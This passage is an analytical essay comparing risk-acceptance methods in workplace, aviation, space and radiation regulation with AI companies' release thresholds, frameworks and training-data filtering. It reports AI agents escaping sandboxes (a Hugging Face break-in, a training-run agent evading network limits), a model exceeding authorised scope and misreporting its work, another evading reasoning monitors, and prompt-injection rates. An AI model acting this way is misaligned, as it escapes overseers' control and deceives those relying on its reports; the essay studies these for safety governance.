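HSE also treats an activity as unacceptable if nobody can be confident that any control would work. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen and turns straight from a solid into vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control. The ban was based on doubt about the safeguards and did not require a calculated death rate.

An employer's duty to reduce risk continues even below the lower limit. In this broadly acceptable region, HSE usually doesn't ask for further action unless a reasonably practicable measure is available, but the law still requires employers to take such measures. HSE uses the limit mainly to decide where to spend its time.

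### Gross disproportion in numbers

The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure, and an owner could escape civil liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary from a British legal charity, the phrase is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. In the passage that HSE quotes, the owner has a defence only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

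The employer therefore has to justify leaving a measure out. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate.

Between those extremes, a firm can use HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which divides the cost of a measure by the value of its benefits. If the result is greater than a "disproportion factor", the firm can leave the measure out. The factor is always above 1, which gives safety more weight than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would, and it depends on, among other things, how severe and how frequent the harm is. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million at 2001 prices, based on people being willing to pay about £10 each to lower their chance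 of dying by 1 in 100,000. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer.

In an invented example, 20 people work near a toxic gas in a factory. Replacing the gas with a safer chemical would cost £200,000 over the factory's remaining 25 years and cut each worker's yearly risk of death to a fifth, leaving only the risk from other hazards. If the risk today is 1 in 10,000, the replacement lowers it to 1 in 50,000. For 20 workers over 25 years, that prevents an expected 0.04 deaths, worth £40,000, so the cost is five times the benefit. The table repeats the calculation for a more dangerous factory and a much safer one.

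| Yearly risk per worker now | After replacement | Expected deaths prevented | Value | Cost divided by benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | £200,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.04 | £40,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million | 0.0004 | £400 | 500 |

All three factories are already below the upper limit of 1 in 1,000, so a threshold rule with T set there would approve them without any change. Under ALARP, the first must replace the gas and the third need not, though the third would still have to adopt a useful measure that cost £300. Whether the second must replace the gas depends on the disproportion factor. It may keep the gas if the factor is 3 but must replace it if the factor is 10. Discounting future benefits, as HSE does, lowers the £40,000 benefit to about £32,000 and raises the ratio of cost to benefit to just over 6, which changes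 neither answer.

HSE says a firm's ability to afford a measure is not a legitimate factor in assessing its cost. In that respect ALARP is stricter than the simple precedence rule, which counts an alternative as feasible only if the maker can afford it.

It is weaker in another respect, because a cheap safeguard can make eliminating the hazard unreasonable. Suppose that the second factory could instead install a gas detector with an automatic shut-off valve for £20,000, lowering the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. The detector prevents 0.03 deaths, worth £30,000, so the firm must install it. Replacing the gas afterwards would prevent only another 0.01 deaths, worth £10,000. Replacement now costs 20 times its benefit, so even with a disproportion factor of 10 the firm may keep the gas. Without the detector, the same factor would require the firm to replace it.

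HSE normally compares options with the situation that exists now, which would include the detector. The British regulations on hazardous substances partly avoid this problem in the same way as the rules for the solvent tray, by putting replacement ahead of engineering controls. This works well for a new factory, whose operator has to consider replacing the gas before installing a detector, but it helps less at an old factory that already has one.

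There is also some doubt about how far the 1949 judgment can be relied on. The article *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, in the safety trade magazine SHP, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. HSE nevertheless uses it to interpret duties under that Act.

### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

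NASA, the US space agency, also combines a limit with a duty to go below it. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes this approach, which usually measures risk as the probability of losing the crew. NASA sets a threshold for the worst risk it will tolerate on early flights and a stricter goal for the long run. A spacecraft must also be "as safe as reasonably practicable", however safe it already is.

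They argue for the second requirement on moral grounds, saying it is ethically problematic to accept a given level of safety if improving it would be easy. Under their definition of "reasonably practicable", engineers compare the available designs, giving safety more weight than cost, schedule or technical performance, and reject a design if a modest sacrifice in those areas would make it much safer. The definition does not use a disproportion factor. The answer depends on managers' judgement, and several designs may qualify.

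A risk estimate can include only the accident scenarios that engineers have thought of. Earlier analyses had missed or underrated the interactions that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. On Challenger, hot gas leaking past a seal reached the external fuel tank, and on Columbia, insulating foam punctured a wing. A later NASA review found that the shuttle's risk from unknown or underappreciated scenarios was at first at least three times its risk from known ones.

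Dezfuli and colleagues propose setting the builder's target by subtracting a margin for unknown risks from the acceptable risk. Suppose NASA will tolerate a 4 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew and, as with the shuttle, three-quarters of the true risk is probably missing from the analysis. The margin is then 3 in 1,000, and the builder must show that the known scenarios add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. The margin shrinks as flights reveal the missing scenarios.

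The builder has to show that it meets the target, while the organisation above it has to justify the target, including the margin. This matters because a builder that chose its own margin would have a reason to make it small. But the margin is based on experience with similar systems, which is least available for a new kind of system. If a builder cannot meet its target, NASA may relax it where changes in management justify a smaller margin. A weak reviewer could use that to approve a design that should have failed.

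### Radiation and the duty to go lower

American radiation protection rules require nuclear operators to keep workers' and the public's doses under fixed limits, and to reduce them further where that is reasonable. This second duty, known as "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), is in dispute.

In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, told the commission to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. The order called both flawed, partly because they lead to protection against doses below natural background levels. It asked the commission to consider fixed limits instead and to issue final rules by November 2026. In 2021 the commission had rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model because it found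 that the petitioners had not made an adequate case.

Much of the disagreement over removing ALARA, the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, is about whether a safe dose exists. If radiation is harmless below some dose, a fixed limit under that dose gives up no protection. If the linear model is right and every dose adds some risk, removing ALARA would leave only the limit, and operators could keep doses just under it even when lowering them was cheap. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) faced a similar choice over workplace chemicals and used two kinds of exposure limit. Where there was evidence of a safe level, it could set a standard at which workers faced minimal risk, and meeting that standard was normally enough. Where scientists could find no safe level and the harm was serious, it set a maximum and required employers to go as far below it as was reasonably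 practicable.

The complaint about cost is not decisive by itself, because ALARA already excuses measures that are unreasonable for the dose they avoid. If operators spend heavily on trivial doses anyway, regulators could correct that by defining "reasonable" more clearly, for instance by setting a monetary value for each unit of dose avoided. A fixed limit is simpler, though, and operators could be surer that an inspector would not ask for more.

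### What a fixed number does well

That certainty is one advantage of a threshold, since two outside inspectors with the same risk estimate should reach the same answer. ALARP requires them to judge costs that the firm knows better than they do, using a disproportion factor that HSE does not fix. A precedence rule leaves similar room for argument about what is feasible.

A number also lets people compare designs and industries. In the factory example, the same £200,000 prevents 500 times as many deaths in the most dangerous factory as in the safest. For this reason, the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths. It predicts that they will increase spending on safety in some areas and curb it in others, where the benefits do not justify the costs. A rule that always requires the highest-ranked measure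 ignores whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

Thresholds also protect people from risks that are expensive to reduce. As HSE points out, neither weighing costs against benefits nor following a precedence rule sets a maximum risk. An upper limit is based on the premise that everyone is entitled to some level of protection regardless of cost.

A limit fixed in advance is also harder for a developer to adjust in its own favour. Once a company has spent years on a design, it has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable, and if it sets the limit after seeing the risk estimate, it can choose one that the design meets. Under section 25.1309, an aircraft manufacturer knows before it starts what counts as catastrophic and how rare it must be. Setting the limit early also lets the public debate it. Bloomfield and Rushby regard tolerable risk as a social and political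 question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They also report that the answer differs by technology, citing a judgement that people are 100 times less tolerant of being killed by a self-driving car than by a human driver, a difference that engineers cannot derive from the car's design.

These advantages depend on the risk estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is from how sure the assessors are. Suppose assessors put the risk of a disaster at 1 in a million a year and are 95% confident, and that if they are wrong the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times their estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the assessment is mistaken. For aircraft parts, engineers can reduce that doubt with failure records and a second line of defence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that for systems built on machine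 learning, assessors must rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and that these give "very low confidence".

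## Risk and capability thresholds in AI release decisions

Aviation and workplace regulators set limits on risk, such as the chance of losing an aircraft in an hour of flight. AI companies also publish thresholds, but most are based on other measures, such as a model's capabilities or test scores. A company can therefore report that a model has crossed one threshold and met another without saying how likely the model is to hurt people.

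### Four kinds of threshold

A risk threshold, the T in the threshold rule, is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The closest example in a current company document is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian law. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risks "exceed acceptable risk levels". The framework gives figures for severity, and the risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It describes probability only as "foreseeable and material". An inspector who knew that a model had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to such an incident could not tell from the framework whether OpenAI should release it.

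A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers set safeguards or a halt. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) defines one example, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown software flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at this level on 1 September 2026.

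Risk depends on more than a model's capability. The same model is far less dangerous on an isolated computer than in a public app. Safeguards also depend on measuring capability correctly. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

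The third kind is a benchmark score used as an acceptance criterion, where a developer approves a model if its score on a set of test questions meets a cut-off. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had two such cut-offs until June 2026. OpenAI instead uses preset scores in automated tests before deployment to flag models that may have reached a capability threshold. Human experts then investigate those models further.

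A safeguard-performance target states how well a protection should work. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and that it adds about 20% to the computing the company needs. On 20 September, an agent in a training run, which was supposed to be offline, got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. The alert came well within the target, which does not cover how long people take to act on an alert.

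Developers can also set targets for how well they test a safeguard. Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October 2026. Meeting it shows that Anthropic searches well for weaknesses, but does not measure how often the classifiers fail.

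### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice brings several of these thresholds together and gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing "systemic" (large-scale) risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's framework. xAI's framework (2026), effective from 30 June, also takes its terminology and its four main risk areas from the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

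xAI describes a procedure in which the developer identifies each systemic risk, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The developer then applies acceptance criteria to each risk, with a margin of safety, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if all of them are acceptable. Including the overall risk goes further than the aviation rule, which limits each failure condition separately. But neither company explains how it would add the probability of a cyberattack to the probability of losing control.

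The developer writes its own criteria. OpenAI has set three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company calls them "risk tiers", although they mostly describe what a model can do. It has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. The highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI makes "a holistic judgment" from all the evidence about whether a model has reached this tier. Reaching it does not in itself make the risk unacceptable, because OpenAI then considers whether its safeguards are sufficient for a model of that ability.

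The safety margin is meant to allow for error. NASA subtracts its margin from the acceptable risk. OpenAI has no numerical level of acceptable risk to subtract from, so its margin consists of two cautious practices. If the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. It also treats the abilities found in one round of testing as a minimum, since users may later find better ways of drawing them out. These practices guard against underestimating the model, but they include no set allowance for a classifier that works less well in use than in tests.

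If the risk is not acceptable, xAI's listed options are to limit some features to trusted users, add controls for particular types of user, or repeat the assessment. If it is acceptable, the developer may go ahead. Neither company's procedure includes a check on whether a model without the hazard would have served the same purpose, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, mentions eliminating risks through design.

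### How the companies decide on release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a second set of rules, for the dangers the company considers most serious. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and according to Help Net Security it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. "Minimized" alone suggests a duty to keep reducing risk, as in ALARP, but "sufficiently" makes the requirement a threshold. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but the April 2025 version was still in use in late October. Reaching Critical adds conditions to a release but does not prevent it. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which meets the Critical threshold, to paying ChatGPT users and outside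 developers, with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra.

Since the summer, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. At each stage, reviewers assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI does not require them to ask whether the company could have built the model without the hazard.

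Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed triggers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed this substantially. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", in a list that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

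Anthropic still uses capability thresholds, and in 2026 it revised two of them, on AI that automates AI research and on novel biological and chemical weapons. But it now relies mostly on published risk reports. *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes numbered claims, including "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, and it is pervasive when it is not confined to particular contexts. Numbering the claims is useful because readers can dispute each one separately, but there is no published limit to compare them with. Anthropic weighs a model's benefits against its risks, and none of the main sections of its policy covers comparing the model with a version without the hazard.

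Google DeepMind's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 the company also added Tracked Capability Levels for some risks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment that identifies risks, analyses the model's capabilities and ends with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The company also applies some mitigations during ordinary development, before a model reaches a critical level. These could include eliminating a hazard early, but the assessment as described does not require the company to try.

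Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's method of writing threat scenarios and tracing the causal pathways that could lead to each outcome, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected company network. Meta then lists the capabilities that would enable that outcome. When it assessed an open-weight coding model, which anyone can download, Meta placed the model at the framework's "moderate" level, partly because releasing it would add little to the risk from models already available.

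Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. If each company adds only a little risk beyond what others have released, total risk can keep rising while every release passes. Such a comparison also gives Meta no reason to remove a hazard that rival models already have. Meta's threat-modelling method, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, has no step for seeking a design without the hazard.

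### xAI's two cut-offs

xAI is the one company of the five that published plain numbers for accepting a model, and it has since withdrawn them. Under the framework of xAI (2025), dated 30 December, a model could be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if its "dishonesty rate" was below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

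Under these cut-offs, a model that lied in 49 of 100 MASK cases would have passed. So would a model that answered 4 of 100 restricted questions, even if those were the four most dangerous. Users can also keep rephrasing a question. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one answer about 87% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a low success rate per question does not mean that a persistent attacker is unlikely to succeed.

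AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that xAI did not say whether the 1 in 20 cut-off applied to users who try to get round a model's refusals with jailbreak prompts. The company considered its Grok 4 model strong in biology and chemistry, so preventing misuse depended on the safeguards. Such a model can pass a cut-off on answers with all its dangerous knowledge intact, just as the ventilated solvent tray passed with the solvent still in it.

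xAI also did not apply the dishonesty cut-off consistently. For Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, it wrote that the MASK results did not pose serious concerns, since it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the criterion had no exception for intended use.

Other weaknesses were outside the cut-offs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports that the model violated the rules on 30% of AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives AI agents harmful tasks. Attackers succeeded 33% of the time on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in other material can hijack a model. In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 almost never complied with harmful requests. xAI released the model and said it would keep exploring mitigations for agents.

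The June 2026 framework includes neither cut-off. xAI now promises to apply acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" and to reach "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It also says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", in a sentence that appears word for word in OpenAI's document. OpenAI defines tiers for three of its four risks, but xAI defines none.

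The new framework covers more risks than the old one and commits xAI to estimating probability and severity, which the benchmark scores could not measure. It is also much harder to check. Anyone with the restricted questions could have tested whether a model met the 1 in 20 threshold, but nobody outside the company can test an overall judgement. The law may encourage vagueness, because a company is less likely to break a promise that contains no number. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

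### The case for a numeric tolerance

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make an early and careful argument for putting numbers on AI risk. They observe that companies defined their thresholds in terms of model capabilities and did not seem to use risk thresholds, although other industries do. They distinguish two uses for a risk threshold. A developer can use it directly, comparing a model's estimated risk with the limit to inform the release decision, or indirectly, to help decide where to set capability thresholds and how strong safeguards must be.

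In an invented example of using a risk threshold indirectly, a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model helps somebody carry out an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen would carry a 1 in 2,000 chance a year without safeguards. That is five times the limit, so the ability to guide a novice becomes a capability threshold. Safeguards must then stop at least 4 in 5 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the company adds a safety margin by aiming for 1 in 20,000, the safeguards must stop 9 in 10, and that figure becomes the safeguard-performance target.

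Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to guide those decisions directly. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk thresholds.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, has turned the same idea into a list of requirements. Stelling and her colleagues there want a developer to state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. The developer should then pair measurable signs of danger with measurable signs that its safeguards work. If a model reaches a given level of danger, the safeguards must reach the matching level of performance, and if they cannot, the developer should pause. The developer should also use risk modelling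 to show that each pair keeps the remaining risk below the stated limit.

They give two reasons for making the tolerance explicit. A company that states no limit still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot easily examine it. A stated limit also makes any weakening visible, as with xAI's cut-offs, where critics could see exactly what the company dropped. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had done something similar a year earlier, when its final framework of August 2025 left out specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

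The risk is hard to estimate. The 1 in 2,000 in the example would come from expert judgement about how many people want to make a pathogen, how many would succeed with help, and how many would have succeeded anyway. Aviation engineers have failure records for their parts, but some of the worst harms from AI, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, could be irreversible or global, which leaves no series of smaller accidents to learn from. A model might also hide a dangerous ability during tests. A false estimate could be worse than admitting ignorance if it led a regulator to stop asking questions.

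The calculation in this example uses the risk tolerance to determine how strong the safeguards must be, but it leaves out the option of removing the hazard. A developer that kept the pathogen material out of its training data might never need the classifier.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues used these requirements to grade the published frameworks of twelve companies that had signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Risk tolerance is part of the analysis area. One basic criterion is whether the company defines a maximum acceptable risk for every risk it covers, at least in words, for example as a scenario.

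One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. They graded only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly, and one that ignored its own promises could score well.

| Company | Overall | Analysing risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
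| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. None published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. The combined row shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice found among the twelve. That score is lowest for analysing risks, so copying rivals would help least there.

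The grades measure whether a commitment exists, not its quality. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well on capability thresholds set too high to identify a dangerous model. By the same logic, a company could earn credit for stating a reckless risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%. Some of the graded documents are now out of date, including Anthropic's version 2.2.

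The grading barely covers the removal of hazards. Stelling and colleagues divide mitigations into three types: security against theft or escape of the model, deployment measures such as filters and monitoring, and processes that give positive evidence of safety. Their account of the four areas includes no question about whether the developer could have removed the hazard by design. A company could therefore improve its grade by writing down a risk tolerance and proving that its filters meet it, while a rival that had removed the dangerous ability might get no extra credit.

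The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, covers much more than written frameworks and gives a somewhat different order. It also ranked Anthropic first overall, but Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. Given the index's broader scope, xAI's fall cannot be attributed only to the loss of its cut-offs.

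### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model performed worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name.

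A capability threshold does not explain the decision. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, and a month later it released GPT-6.1 Terra at the same level. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that this model is also Critical for cybersecurity. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that reaches the High level for AI self-improvement. If dangerous ability had been the obstacle, OpenAI would have had more reason to hold back the November model than the earlier two.

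OpenAI did not publish any estimate of the harm GPT-6.1 Astra might cause, or a limit that it exceeded. The "bar" was a standard of behaviour, and outsiders cannot easily tell where it lies. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. A lack of honest reporting was one of Jain's two criticisms of the shelved model. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better overall, or OpenAI's extra safeguards may have made up the difference, but the published results do not show which.

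The comparison with the predecessor resembles a precedence rule, because OpenAI already had a safer alternative that did much the same job and behaved better on the tests in question. The resemblance is loose, though. GPT-6 Astra had the same hazard to some degree, and Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. No published OpenAI rule required the comparison, and the timing may have mattered too, since the company had just paused training of its most capable models after the incident of 20 September.

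Removing the hazard also involved a trade-off, which Jain described as OpenAI having to choose between making a model more persistent at difficult tasks and making sure it did not act without permission. Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent that works alone, so a model without the hazard might not have served the same purpose.

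## Removing a dangerous capability from a model

Where an AI safety measure falls in the order of precedence depends on whether the hazard remains while the measure is working. Here the hazard is a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. The table sorts seven common measures into the five steps of MIL-STD-882E.

| Measure | Is the hazard still present? | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
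| Leaving material out of the training data | No, if the ability never forms. Otherwise a weaker version remains | 1, or 2 if incomplete |
| Withholding a tool | Not for harms that need the tool. The model's knowledge is unchanged | 1 for those harms |
| Unlearning | Yes, in suppressed form | 2 |
| Refusal training | Yes. The model usually declines to use the ability | 2 |
| Classifiers | Yes, behind a filter | 3 |
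| Monitoring | Yes. Staff may hear about misuse in time to stop it | 4 |
| Usage policies | Yes. Customers have promised not to use it | 5 |

Withholding a tool eliminates only some harms. A chatbot without an email tool cannot send fraudulent emails, but it can still write them for a user to send.

Unlearning is further training meant to suppress something a model has already learned, and refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Both change the model itself, so they fit the standard's second step, design alteration, better than its third, which covers added devices.

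Monitoring on its own is a warning device. Ziosi and colleagues say it supports detection and escalation more than it reduces risk directly. The slow response to OpenAI's alert of 20 September shows why. A monitor that automatically blocks an action would belong in step 3, with the workshop's heater cut-out.

A higher step does not guarantee stronger protection. Refusal training ranks above classifiers, but a jailbreak that works on the model may still fail against a separate classifier. If the developer publishes the model for download, refusal training protects better, because anyone can run the model without the classifier, while the refusals stay in the model until someone trains them away.

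### Level and rank

Ziosi and colleagues start from ISO/IEC's three-step hierarchy and arrange AI measures by the level at which they act. Data-level measures change what the model learns from, and model-level measures change the model afterwards. System-level measures add monitors and filters around the model, and ecosystem-level measures give other organisations information and tools. Ziosi and colleagues treat this order as a guide to how effective the measures are.

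The two orderings agree for most of the table. Filtering is at the data level, unlearning and refusal training are at the model level, and classifiers and monitoring are at the system level. Documentation, the item on their list closest to a usage policy, comes last.

Withholding a tool is a system-level control rather than the removal of a capability from the model. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, assign control of a model's tools, permissions and network connections to the software around the model. But cutting a connection can remove a hazard completely. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents got out through a package-installation service that had limited internet access. They could not have used that route without an outside connection, whatever the model had learned.

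Filtering training data can also leave a hazard untouched. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the model's training text, and that filters for particular harms will come later. The filtering done so far acts at the highest level, but it does not target knowledge of weapons.

Ziosi and colleagues partly concede the point. They doubt that a developer can choose a measure by its level alone, because only some abilities respond to changes in the training data. The developer still has to check what remains in the finished system.

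### Choosing what to leave out

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Filtering removes some of that text before pretraining. People can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to choose which ones to remove.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make weapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few to need further review. In the full version of the filter, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents judged the rest. This version used less than 1% of the computing that training the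 model required.

They tried a strong filter and a weaker one. The strong filter dropped every document the keyword search had caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the smaller set for the final stage of pretraining. The weaker filter treated the main set the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it dropped about 5%. The difference between 9% and 5% gives an idea of how much text a keyword search discards that a more careful check would keep.

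Researchers at Anthropic also gave up some accuracy to reduce cost. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best method was to prompt a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written definition of harmful content. It scored 0.96 on the F1 scale, where 1 means a classifier catches every harmful document and flags no harmless ones. Running it over a whole training set would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller classifier that scored 0.94.

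Those scores came from documents that a language model had written for the test, and real training text may be harder to classify. When Chen and colleagues combined the small classifier with the large one in a two-step filter, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained without filtering, although they wanted it to do worse.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, instead of whole documents. If an article about water-saving greenhouses mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a token filter can drop just that phrase, whereas a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. To label tokens, they used an existing tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features with readable descriptions, and marked the tokens that strongly activated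 several medical features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. During pretraining, they either let the model read the marked tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the subject to be removed and biology as a stand-in for the related subject the model should keep.

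It is hard to tell how much the large companies filter their training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's documentation for its downloadable model describes filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive". She and her colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result, which an inspector applying a precedence rule would need to know.

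### What filtered models no longer know

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained each one on 550 billion tokens, whether or not its training data had been filtered.

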